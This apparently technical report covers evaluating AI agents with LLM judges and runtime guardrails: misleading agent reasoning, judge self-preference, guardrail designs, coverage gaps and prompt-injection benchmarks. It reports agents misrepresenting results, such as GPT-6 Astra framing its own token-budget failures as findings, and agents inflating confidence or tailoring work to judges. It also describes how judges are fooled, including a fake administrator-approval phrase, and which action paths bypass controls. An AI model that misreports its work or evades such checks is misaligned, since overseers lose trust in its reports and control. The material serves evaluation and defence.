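Missing answers from the agent need the same care. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, and it set their token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If the models had been right in 70% of the runs they finished, counting the empty runs as wrong would have lowered their success rate to about 55%. Inspect's rules treat an empty answer as the tested model's failure, so they would not have prevented this mistake,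 and someone has to notice that the evaluator's settings caused the empty answers.

### When the stated reasoning misleads the judge

Evaluators often include the agent's stated reasoning in the judge's prompt to help the judge understand the actions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested what happens when that reasoning is wrong. It used 800 trajectories of agents using websites, covering 659 tasks such as booking and shopping. A language model rewrote the reasoning at every step, while the agent's actions and observations, such as screenshots, stayed the same. Any change in the verdict therefore had to come from the rewritten reasoning. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 served as judges.

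Some rewrites changed only the style, so that the agent sounded more competent or more careful. Others made false claims about the agent's progress, the website or what the task required. In one case the agent picked the wrong check-in date, but the rewritten reasoning contained the right one. The judge correctly failed the original run but passed the rewritten one, even though the record still showed the wrong click.

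The paper's summary reports that false passes rose by up to 90%, which is a relative increase. For GPT-4o, invented progress raised the false-pass rate by 27.3 percentage points, or 93.8%, which implies a rise from about 29% of failed runs to about 56%. Relative figures can make a fairly robust judge look bad. In one comparison, o4-mini's rate rose by 117%, but that was only 7.5 points from a base of about 6%. Changing only the style typically added 5 to 10 points. A judge's accuracy on the original trajectories poorly predicted how much the rewrites would mislead it.

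Misread screenshots do not fully explain the effect. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, invented progress still raised GPT-4o's false-pass rate by 17.5 points.

A small test also used real differences in how agents reasoned. Two agents built on GPT-5 mini attempted 50 web tasks. One was told to report problems faithfully, and the other was told to sound confident and play problems down. Their true success rates were nearly identical, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points.

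None of the remedies solved the problem. A prompt warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the rise in false passes from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. For Pixtral-12B, a small open model, the rise fell only from 36 to 32 points. Having the judge first list the task's key requirements and then grade against them worked less consistently than the warning.

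Extra computation also brought limited gains. Taking a majority vote over 32 judgments instead of four lowered GPT-4o's increase under invented progress from nearly 93% to about 84%, apparently in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4 improved more when it could reason for longer. Its increase fell from roughly 36% with a limit of 1,000 tokens to 22% with a limit of 8,000.

Adding warnings or removing the reasoning altogether lowered the share of correct fail verdicts that judges reversed, by up to 30 to 40% in relative terms, but also lowered the share of genuine successes that judges recognized by 10 to 20 percentage points. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that these remedies mostly made judges stricter, without making them better at distinguishing real progress from false claims. For example, if 40 of 100 runs succeeded, a warning that lowered the false-pass rate by 9 points and the recognition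 of successes by 15 points would prevent about five false passes and cause six false fails.

The experiment tested how judges respond to misleading reasoning but did not measure how often agents produce it. The agents worked on websites whose state they could not manipulate, so the results may not apply to coding agents, which can alter the files a judge inspects. Newer judges may also be harder to mislead.

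### Whether to show the reasoning

Removing the agent's stated reasoning prevents this kind of false pass, which is why some guardrails withhold it from their classifiers. But it also removes useful evidence. In *Gaming the Judge*, the share of true successes that judges recognized fell by up to 13 points when they saw no reasoning, probably because a series of clicks alone is hard to interpret. In the forbidden-refund task, the reasoning might show that the agent refused only because the lookup tool had failed, or that it planned to issue the refund later.

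Whether to show the judge the agent's reasoning can depend on the criterion. The judge can check what happened, such as whether the agent canceled the right booking, using only tool results and the database. Assessing why it happened requires the reasoning, which the judge should treat as the agent's account. Even if the reasoning is hidden, the agent's messages can contain the same false claims, so the rubric should always include an instruction to check claims against tool results.

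An evaluator can also have the judge grade each run twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without, and send the runs whose grades differ to a person. A run that passes only when the judge sees the reasoning is either a success that is hard to follow from the actions or a failure that the agent described well. This doubles the number of gradings, but a person reads only the runs where the reasoning changed the grade.

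### Testing a judge on damaged runs

*BabelJudge* tests a judge without human labels. It starts with a correct trajectory, damages a copy in a known way and asks the judge which of the two is better, so the right answer is always the original. The software presents each pair in both orders because some judges favor whichever option comes first.

KC defines nine kinds of damage. Four change a tool call: a wrong argument value, a missing required argument, a meaningless extra argument, and a call to the wrong tool. The others insert a call to an invented tool, remove an intermediate step, alter a tool's result, cut the run off halfway, or pad it with repeated steps. Separate measures record how often the judge detects wrong or missing arguments, detects invented tools, and prefers a padded run because of its length.

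Most agent graders assess one run at a time, so an evaluator would have to adapt the method. For the permitted refund, the tests might be:

| Change to a correct run | Right response from a pass-or-fail judge |
|---|---|
| The refund call says $420 instead of $240 | Change the verdict to a fail |
| The agent cancels the booking but the record stops before the refund | Change the verdict to a fail |
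| A call to a nonexistent fee-waiver tool appears before the cancellation | Note the invented tool, and fail the run if the rubric forbids such calls |
| The lookup appears five times in a row | Keep the verdict as it was |

The method depends on the damage making the run worse. Removing an intermediate step may still leave a good run, in which case the judge is right to find no difference. KC acknowledges that the original trajectories also need careful checking, since the ones supplied with the software are handmade demonstrations.

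KC reports no results for the trajectory tests. The published figures come from the equivalent tests on written answers, which used one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, and ten original answers in each of four languages. In English, the judge chose the original in 81.5% of the comparisons it decided, but gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of pairs. It preferred answers padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 judgments in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%). These counts are too small for firm conclusions about either language.

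KC also combines the measures into a single reliability score:

R = (0.6a + 0.4c) × (1 − 0.8|d|) × (1 − 0.7 max(0, 2v − 1))

Here a is the judge's accuracy, c is the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders, d is the difference in the original's win rate between the two orders, and v is the share of padded answers that the judge prefers. The last factor falls below 1 only when v exceeds one half, so a judge that prefers padding half the time is not penalized. The separate measures are therefore more informative than the total. KC's trajectory score uses the same general structure, with a further penalty for missing invented tools.

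### Judges that favor their own work

Language models tend to rate their own output, or that of related models, too highly. This self-preference is hard to measure because a judge's own text may simply be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) addresses this by comparing answers of equal quality. It also reports that having judges score several separate dimensions reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

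Pombal and colleagues used tasks that a program can grade correctly. They turned unit tests for programming problems and instructions such as "no commas" into yes-or-no criteria, then looked only at criteria that an output had failed. For each of 12 judges, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own output by its average rate for output from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5.

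On the programming problems, most judges had a ratio significantly above 1, so objective criteria do not remove the bias. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, although it graded 97% of all criteria correctly. A ratio can be this large even when both error rates are small. For example, error rates of 4% and 0.2% give a ratio of 20. On the written instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

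The effect on scores was easier to see on HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants with more subjective criteria. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference moved scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. Self-preference affected criteria about communication more than criteria about accuracy, and it also had a larger effect on criteria that deduct points for a fault. Some judges showed no self-preference, and both Llama 4 models were biased against their own answers. All of this evidence comes from written answers and code, so the effect may differ in size for agent trajectories.

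Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own output and could increase it.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents on its freelance projects also overrated their own work, so it added a separate agent that criticizes each deliverable until it approves the work or the budget runs out. This improved the results. But if the same model also served as the final judge, the agent would already have revised its work to suit that judge, and the score could rise more than the quality.

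The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family than the agent. No such judge exists for a leaderboard that includes every major family. A panel of judges from several families reduces the bias, but Pombal and colleagues found that some bias remains and that the judges' quality mattered more than their diversity. The evaluator could also exclude judges from an agent's own family when scoring that agent, but different agents would then face different judges, and a stricter panel could lower an agent's score by more than self-preference would have raised it.

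## Placing guardrails in the run

Unlike a grader, a guardrail has to decide while the agent waits, using only what has happened so far.

### One intercepted call

Suppose the customer in the forbidden-refund task keeps insisting, and the model proposes a $240 refund on the basic economy booking. Inspect first checks that the arguments have the form the tool expects. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a malformed call fails before any approver receives it.

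Inspect then gives the approver the proposed call, the message that came with it, the conversation so far and a readable view of the call. The refund call contains only a booking number and an amount, so the approver has to get the fare type from the earlier lookup result in the conversation.

Giving a guardrail more context can make it less effective. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guardrails on simulated household robots, using harmful instructions disguised to get past safety measures. EMBGuard, a trained classifier, failed to intervene in 33% of the harmful episodes when it checked only the instruction, and in 64% when it also received the robot's camera image.

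The approver returns one of Inspect's five decisions:

| Verdict | What happens to the refund call | What the agent receives next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | It runs as proposed | The tool's result |
| Modify | It runs with different arguments, such as $240 instead of a mistaken $420 | The result of the modified call |
| Reject | It does not run | A notice of the rejection, with the approver's explanation |
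| Escalate | It waits for the next approver, perhaps a person | Whatever follows from that approver's decision |
| Terminate | It does not run | Nothing, because the run ends |

A modification can change only the arguments. If an approver substitutes a different tool, neither tool runs and the sample fails with an error.

Other guardrails have verdicts for doubtful cases. The guardrail in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) returns "execute", "refuse" or "ask", and "ask" comes with a clarifying question for the person in charge. *DreamGuard* (2026) has a "hold" verdict for weak evidence and for risk that has built up over several individually harmless steps.

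After a guardrail blocks an action, the response the agent receives affects whether it can still finish the task. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping the run with returning feedback. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while the tool results contain an attacker's instructions (prompt injection). Both arrangements used the same guardrail model, TS-Guard.

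| GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Stop the run when the guardrail fires | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Return the guardrail's feedback and continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Feedback prevented almost as many attacks as stopping the run and doubled the completion rate. The comparison is imperfect because the setup that stopped runs also had a separate input filter. With a smaller agent, Qwen2.5-14B, task completion was 42.6% without a guardrail, 42.7% with feedback, and 36.5% when runs were stopped.

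The guardrail's explanation to the agent matters, as does letting the agent continue. On another benchmark, the Qwen agent carried out 7% of injected attacks when it received TS-Guard's full analysis, but 26% when it received only the safety rating. In the refund task, an agent told only "rejected" might try again with a smaller amount, while "Rejected: basic economy fare booked three days ago" gives it the reason it needs to answer the customer.

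An agent can keep proposing bad calls, so the software needs to limit its attempts. In *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the agent gets two retries with corrective feedback, after which the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person. When Inspect tests a finished product that runs its own tools, it ends the sample after three consecutive rejected responses. In that setup, rejecting one call also discards every other call in the same response, so the log can show an approval for a call that never ran.

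Naik and colleagues' checks look for wrong arguments, skipped tools and unnecessary calls. With these checks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 30 of the 151 scenarios it had previously failed, and failed 2 of the 429 it had previously passed. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the checks, helped write the scenarios and judged the results, so some of the gain may come from agents adjusting their work to what the judge scores highly.

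### The refund policy as a rule

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing guardrail rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an action. Their example concerns a request to send $100 to Bob: before any transfer, if the recipient is not a verified family member, the agent must ask the user to confirm. The airline's refund policy could look like this:

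```text
rule @check_refund
trigger
    issue_refund
check
    !booking_is_refundable
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end
```

The trigger is an event, here a proposed call to the refund tool. It can also be a change in the environment or the end of the task. The condition is a list of yes-or-no functions, called predicates, and the rule applies only if all of them return true. The exclamation mark means "not".

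AgentSpec has four kinds of action. `stop` ends the task, `user_inspection` refers the decision to a person, `invoke_action` runs a prepared action, and `llm_self_examine` sends the model a description of the violation and prompts it to plan another step. `stop` would protect the airline's money but leave the customer without an explanation, so a grader that requires an explanation would fail the run.

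Most of the policy is in `booking_is_refundable`, an ordinary Python function that someone has to write. It should return true only if the record shows a flexible fare or a booking less than 24 hours old. Suppose the condition were instead `is_basic_economy`, and the function searched the conversation for the fare type. If the agent never looked up the booking, the function would find nothing and return false, and the refund would go through. `booking_is_refundable` would block that refund because it requires proof that the booking is refundable.

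AgentSpec takes the same approach with a household robot. Its rule for pouring liquids lists objects that can safely get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot from pouring onto anything else. The rule prevented 96 risky scenarios.

With the full set of handwritten rules, the robot carried out no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories. Without the rules, it had completed up to 79% of them, depending on the category. The success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the developers had written the rules for the benchmark's known hazards. In the later robot comparison by Wang and colleagues, which drew on the same benchmark but disguised the instructions, AgentSpec did not intervene in 83% of the harmful episodes whose instructions had been reworded to sound innocent. Harm occurred in 22.6% of those episodes, compared with 32.4% without a guardrail. The two tests differ in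 several ways, so they do not isolate the cause, but they show that the zero result does not carry over to every setting.

Language models can also write the rules, but they typically make some too narrow and others too broad. In a test of coding agents, rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87% of risky programs. Some of these rules covered only the sensitive files named in o1's examples and missed similar ones. For the robot, o1 turned a vague instruction about unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

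### Rules, classifiers and guardrail agents

A fixed rule is readable and gives the same result for the same input, but it is hard to write one that determines whether an email is threatening or whether a tool call serves the user's purpose. For such questions, developers use either a trained classifier, which is a model that labels each proposed action, or a guardrail agent, which takes several steps of reasoning or checking before it decides.

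Mou and colleagues built the classifier TS-Guard by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. Before each tool call, it generates a short analysis and three labels: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call is connected to an injected attack, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. During training, each wrong label lowered the reward by a third of its maximum.

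They tested it on recorded steps from three benchmarks. The AgentDojo portion contains 868 safe calls and 352 unsafe ones. The last column here follows from the published accuracy and the share of unsafe calls each model caught:

| Model | Accuracy | Unsafe calls flagged | Safe calls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 91.7% | 89.5% | about 7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (a content-safety classifier) | 74.8% | 21.9% | about 4% |
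| ShieldAgent-THU (a classifier for agents) | 60.9% | 97.2% | about 54% |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 55.7% | 100% | about 62% |

GPT-4o caught every attack, but it did so by flagging most calls as attacks. According to Mou and colleagues, many models flag harmless calls just because an injected instruction appears somewhere in the history. Llama Guard 3 missed attacks, probably because a call that sends an email looks little like harmful content.

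TS-Guard's lead was largest on the ASB benchmark, where it scored 95.0% and the next best model scored 65.8%. Its training data included other parts of ASB, so AgentDojo is the fairer test. TS-Guard's performance also depends on how the software treats the middle rating, "controversial." If that rating counts as safe, TS-Guard catches only 52.8% of AgentDojo's unsafe calls, because it rated more than a third of them controversial. A developer could instead send calls with that rating to a person for review.

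The guardrail agent AGrail, running on GPT-4o, was much slower than GPT-4o alone but only slightly more accurate. It took 8.75 seconds per check, compared with 1.98 seconds for GPT-4o alone and 1.36 seconds for the guardrail model TS-Guard. Mou and colleagues describe AGrail as taking about eight times as long as a guardrail model, although by these figures it took 6.4 times as long as TS-Guard. On AgentDojo, AGrail's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly flagged calls, was 58.1 out of 100, compared with 56.6 for GPT-4o alone and 86.2 for TS-Guard. These results cover only one guardrail agent on one older model, so they do not rule out that extra reasoning can help.

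Published delays for other checks range from milliseconds to seconds:

| Check | Type | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate the condition |
| Llama Guard 3 | Classifier that returns only a verdict | 0.15 seconds |
| StepGuard | Classifier that generates a longer response | 0.60 seconds |
| Safety Sentry | Model that gives a verdict and a reason | 1.57 seconds |

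These times come from different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that its checks took 34.5% less time than TS-Guard's on the same equipment, which implies about 0.92 seconds for TS-Guard. StepGuard's checks took up 7.2% of the total time for an AgentDojo task. Safety Sentry's check added about 42% to the time of each step for an agent running on GPT-5.5. Its developers argue that the written reason saves time later, because a person who sees only "unsafe" has to examine the whole situation again.

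A guardrail can combine these methods. For example, a rule could block refunds that the database shows are forbidden, and a classifier could examine only the calls that no rule settles. The names of these methods are also used loosely. Naik and colleagues call their guardrails rule-based, but a language model performs every check.

### What a runtime check can enforce

No guardrail, however accurate, can enforce some policies. A classical computer science result from 2000 is that a monitor that watches a program and can stop it can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose every violation happens within a finite sequence of actions and can't be undone by anything the program does later.

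*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this result to agents. Ray requires a guardrail to be sound, meaning that no sequence of actions it lets through breaks the rule, and transparent, meaning that it never changes a sequence that obeys the rule. A guardrail that blocks everything is sound but not transparent. Ray proves that if a guardrail gets correct answers to the questions its rule depends on, it can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the guardrail's memory can track whether the actions so far comply.

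A guardrail can enforce a spending cap. Suppose no customer may receive more than $240 in refunds per day. The guardrail keeps each customer's total for the day, s, and allows a new refund v only if s + v ≤ 240. It can enforce a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access in the same way.

Ray's example of an unenforceable rule is "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". No finite record can prove a violation, because the confirmation might still come later. A guardrail that allows the payment cannot take the money back if the confirmation never comes, but blocking the payment would also stop an agent that would have confirmed.

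The permitted refund raises the same problem, because a canceled flexible ticket should eventually lead to a refund. A guardrail cannot enforce a requirement that has no deadline, but a grader can check for the refund once the run is over. A developer can also give the rule a deadline, such as forbidding the agent to close the conversation while a refund is still due. The guardrail can then detect and block an early close, although it still cannot make the agent issue the refund.

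Ray identifies four ways in which agents strain the classical theory.

**Fallible judgment.** A rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients depends on a model recognizing personal information. If the model misses each violation independently with probability β, the chance that at least one of H attempted violations gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^H. With a 2% miss rate and 20 attempts, that is about 33%. Ray also shows that, for any given miss rate, no combination of models or prompts can reduce the rate of false blocks below a certain minimum without more information.

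Guaranteeing a low miss rate also requires enough examples of violations. Ray used a statistical method to set thresholds for 23 judges, and every judge had to block everything to guarantee a miss rate of 5%. This was largely because Ray had only 35 examples of violations and used half of them at a time to set the threshold, which is fewer than the 19 the method needs to support a 5% guarantee without blocking everything.

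**Irreversible effects.** A monitor could enforce Ray's payment rule if it could hold a payment until the confirmation arrived. But many agent tools act immediately, so the guardrail has to allow or block an action before the next event occurs.

Tool calls can contain any name or amount, so the spending cap needs a separate total for each customer. Richer rule languages make rules hard to check. If a language allows two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no program can determine for every rule whether it forbids anything. Ray describes a narrower language in which totals can only increase. This language can still express caps and revocation rules, and a program can determine whether any rule written in it forbids anything.

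Untrusted text from a customer, a website or a tool result can influence both what the agent proposes and the model that checks it. When Ray added a short phrase to the judges' input claiming an administrator's approval, 8 of 11 judges missed significantly more violations, with miss rates rising by 20 to 60 percentage points.

Blocking also changes what the agent proposes next, so recordings of unguarded runs are not enough to fully predict how a guardrail will perform. Ray reran 389 AgentDojo tasks with and without a strict guardrail. The attack succeeded only without the guardrail in 34 tasks and only with it in 5. Ordinary variation between runs may account for some of those five.

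### Which actions reach the guardrail

A guardrail can judge only the actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measures this coverage. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including calls to tool servers, programs that the agent starts and direct network connections. It also describes eight placements for a control, one of which is to have none.

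An action is *checked* if it passes a point where the control evaluates it, and *bypassed* if it takes effect without any evaluation. It is *prevented* if something outside the policy, such as a network block, stops it. The harness in this table is the software that runs the agent's loop. The counts come from Toyoda and colleagues' analysis of each placement:

| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Depends on the setup | Bypassed |
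|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway in front of web-based tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Permission system plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
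| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, covers the most activity but provides the least information about it. It can record that a program opened a file or contacted a server, but not which tool call caused it, and it could not easily distinguish a permitted refund from a forbidden one. A gateway receives the refund call with its arguments but covers few other paths.

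To test the analysis, guardscope replays 15 fixed actions through a real harness without a language model. It starts measuring only after the control has refused a forbidden test action, so that a control that failed to start is not mistaken for one with poor coverage. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happened, and guardscope compares that record with the control's log.

The 15 actions exercised only four of the 15 paths: web-based tool calls, local tool calls, operations by the harness's own process, and direct network connections. The results for the other 11 paths are based only on analysis.

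The permission system and a gateway together evaluated all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. Adding the gateway gave the controls more information about some calls but did not let them evaluate any more actions. The kernel control, ActPlane, evaluated seven of the eight other actions, allowing six and denying one. It missed the remaining action and all seven tool calls.

Toyoda and colleagues say the runs confirmed their analysis, but the analysis had credited the kernel placement with covering both tool-call paths. Their explanation is that the placement sets an upper limit, which a product reaches only if it monitors the right events. A buyer should therefore ask for measurements of the product itself.

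Coverage is also separate from accuracy. A guardrail that checks every forbidden refund and approves them all has still covered them. If the log shows no blocked actions, the agent may have behaved well, or its forbidden actions may never have reached the guardrail. The airline agent has only three tools, so its evaluator can account for every path fairly easily. For a coding agent that can run arbitrary programs, the evaluator needs an independent record of what happened.

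### Guardrails that protect the simulation

An approver can also protect the evaluation itself. Meridian Labs' *Approvals* describes one for Petri, an auditing tool that runs on Inspect. In Petri, a model called the auditor simulates a situation for the target, the model under test. If the target detects that the situation is artificial, the audit may measure its behavior in tests rather than its normal behavior.

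The realism approver intercepts messages, tool results and system instructions that the auditor has prepared for the target. Another model scores each one for realism from 0 to 1, using the target's conversation and tools and the instruction that started the audit as context. By default, Petri delivers content that scores at least 0.6. If the score is lower, Petri withholds the content and sends the auditor an explanation of what gave the test away, and the auditor can try again.

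Signs of a test include placeholder names such as John Doe, suspiciously round numbers, unusually tidy documents and any mention of an evaluation. In the airline example, a message from a customer called John Doe asking about "this refund scenario" would probably need a rewrite.

If the scoring model returns no valid score, the approver lets the content through. The likely harm is one unconvincing message, which a grader can look for afterward. The same default would be a poor choice for a refund check. Inspect is stricter when the code that prepares a tool call for an approver crashes, rejecting the call and telling the model why.

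The choice of scoring model also matters. The auditor model scores its own material unless the evaluator names another model, and a model that writes an unnatural message may also fail to detect the problem.

Evaluators can add their own approvers, which run before the realism check. An example from Meridian Labs rejects content containing specified words, so that the auditor does not leak them to the target. A similar approver could make the simulated customers in τ-bench more reliable. If the customer's messages went through a tool, the approver could compare each one with the customer's instruction and reject any that invented a booking or abandoned the request too early.

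## Measuring what a guardrail blocks, misses and costs

To measure how often a guardrail blocks permitted actions and misses forbidden ones, an evaluator collects proposed actions, has people label each as permitted or forbidden, and gives the guardrail each action with the context it would have during a run. If a guardrail blocks 4 of 100 permitted refunds and misses 10 of 50 forbidden ones, its false-block rate is 4% and its miss rate is 20%.

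A single accuracy figure can hide both rates. In the tests that *StepGuard* reports, the content-safety classifier Qwen3-Guard correctly flagged none of the unsafe tool calls taken from AgentDojo. Its accuracy was still about 71%, because about 71% of the calls in that set are safe. The same work gives separate results for safe and unsafe actions, from which these error rates follow:

| Model | False blocks | Misses |
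|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 73.5% | 1.2% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 57.7% | 3.6% |
| TS-Guard | 5.6% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (a general model) | 1.1% | 77.8% |

The labeled examples should also match the guardrail's job. AgentDoG correctly judged 74.1% of finished runs but only 52.5% of single actions, while TS-Guard correctly judged 71.5% and 84.0%. The two kinds of test use different data, but a difference in difficulty alone would not explain why AgentDoG did better on finished runs and TS-Guard did better on single actions. A model that diagnoses finished runs well may be a poor choice for checking the next tool call. StepGuard, which was trained for both jobs, scored 83.0% on finished runs and 84.8% on single actions.

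### Cases that differ only in authorization

A guardrail can score well on an easy test by learning to treat refunds as suspicious and lookups as harmless. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by keeping the operation fixed and changing only the evidence that somebody authorized it. For example, an employee may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is active but not after the manager revokes it. Each of the 50 scenarios has two permitted versions and two forbidden ones, so a guardrail that always allows or always blocks gets exactly half of the 200 cases right. Three security specialists labeled the cases independently, and all three agreed on 186.

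The test set has 80 lawful and 80 forbidden cases. Software carried out each operation that the guardrail allowed and checked the result:

| Guardrail | Lawful operations completed | Forbidden operations completed | Unusable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65 | 6 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 69 | 17 | 0 |
| Nemotron | 76 | 58 | 12 |
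| Qwen3Guard | 80 | 72 | 0 |

Jing and colleagues included Qwen3Guard, which detects harmful content, as a control. Its result shows that this kind of filter helps little in deciding who is allowed to do what.

A guardrail can also block an operation because the software cannot parse its reply, and counting only prevented violations can hide this fault. In one setup, Qwen3.5-9B had to return its findings and evidence in a structured format, and none of the 80 forbidden operations went through. The model denied only 22 of them. The other 58 failed because the software could not parse the model's output, and the same fault left only 10 of the 80 lawful operations able to run. When the researchers forced the output into the right format, the model still stopped all 80 forbidden operations, and the number of lawful operations completed rose to 71.

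Totals can also hide new errors. Compared with simply asking the model for a decision, the repaired setup completed 13 more lawful requests but failed on two that had worked before. One was a $75 refund by an employee with an active delegation of up to $100. Jing and colleagues therefore recommend setting a fixed list of lawful requests in advance and rejecting any guardrail change that breaks one of them.

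Adding a second guardrail also blocks more lawful requests. On 1,215 requests from public access-control examples, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests and correctly approved 757 of 767 lawful ones. Requiring Safeguard's approval too removed the one error but cut the lawful approvals to 586, raising the share of lawful requests turned away from about 1% to 24%. A second guardrail can be more worthwhile when the existing one is weak. Adding Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and lost only eight lawful ones.

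Authorization can also change after an agent reads a record but before it acts. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) paired harmless changes with dangerous ones across 16 infrastructure operations, then replayed identical proposals under different guardrails. In the airline example, a seat change after the lookup would not affect a refund decision, but a fare class change could make the refund forbidden.

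| The guardrail blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block |
|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| The record's version number has changed | 80% |
| The conditions that make the action safe no longer hold | 0% |

None of the three let through an unsafe action when the designers had listed the danger. When Zheng and colleagues added five unlisted dangers, the guardrail that checked conditions missed all five. When the version check used the version number the agent wrote in its proposal, instead of the one the software had recorded, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe action, because some models wrote a number that happened to match the changed record.

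### Running the agent with the guardrail off and on

A block changes what the agent does next, so the evaluator also runs the same agent on the same tasks with the guardrail off and then on. The evaluator then compares the two sets of runs by the forbidden actions that took effect and the tasks the agent completed.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, did this with a guardrail whose rules are written in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. They translated the enforceable parts of τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom policies into 45 rules. A proof establishes that the guardrail allows a call only if the rules permit it, but a person still has to check that the rules match the policy. Five Qwen models attempted 278 tasks once under each of three conditions, for 1,390 runs per condition:

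| Condition | Tasks completed | Runs in which a language-model judge found a policy violation |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 72.7% | 9.7% |
| Blocked calls return an explanation | 70.9% | 6.5% |
| Blocked calls return only a notice that the call did not run | 68.9% | 5.6% |

Without the guardrail, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, spread over 28 runs, compared with none when it was on. This result is nearly true by definition, because the same rules determine which calls count as forbidden and which calls the guardrail blocks. The judge's verdicts are a more independent check, but the judge was one of the five models under test, and an audit found that it sometimes ignored valid evidence.

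The bare notices lowered task completion by 3.8 points, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.007). With explanations, the drop was 1.8 points, which is compatible with no effect (p = 0.21). The two-point advantage of explanations over bare notices is not significant either (p = 0.13), so it is only weak evidence for the larger benefit that Mou and colleagues found. Explanations had a clearer effect on repeated attempts. Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and agents more often met the missing requirement and then completed the action.

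Results from one run per task are noisy. The largest model completed 75.9% of tasks when block notices gave no explanation and 71.2% when they did. It solved 43 tasks only without explanations, but in 35 of these, the agent in the run with explanations had no calls blocked. It never saw an explanation in those runs, so explanations cannot have caused the failures. Running each task several times under each condition would show how much the results vary when the guardrail stays the same.

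A strict policy can make a guardrail look better than it is. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues gave the guardrail a policy that allowed no changes to data. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom part, where harmless tasks rarely need to change anything, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% and the completion rate barely changed.

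Small changes in a guardrail's error rates on single actions can have larger effects on how many tasks agents complete. StepGuard's developers compared two ways of training it. Their preferred method reduced false blocks from 24.7% to 21.6% but raised misses from 11.7% to 13.6%, so accuracy improved by only 0.7 points. With the resulting guardrail, however, agents completed 90.7% of tasks on AgentDojo, up from 85.3%, and 66.7% on AgentDyn, a similar benchmark, up from 60.0%. The attack success rate rose by only 0.3 points on each. A task can require many permitted calls, and one false block may be enough to make it fail.

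### Counting the attempts

Since a guarded score describes the agent and guardrail together, judging the agent itself requires a log of the blocked attempts.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether a page of written rules restrains coding agents in situations such as a refused connection or a destructive shortcut. A filter in front of a simulated service blocked and logged forbidden requests. None got past the filter in 90 steps, so the agents would have scored perfectly on outcomes alone. But the log recorded 11 forbidden requests across five of those steps, all from one agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model.

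Without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. All 45 used a neutral page of the same length as the rules page, because a scripting error kept the filter on in every relevant run with the rules page or no page. The comparison is therefore not clean, and the experiment cannot show whether the written rules changed the agents' behavior at these boundaries. The lack of forbidden requests reaching the service in the filtered runs is attributable to the filter.

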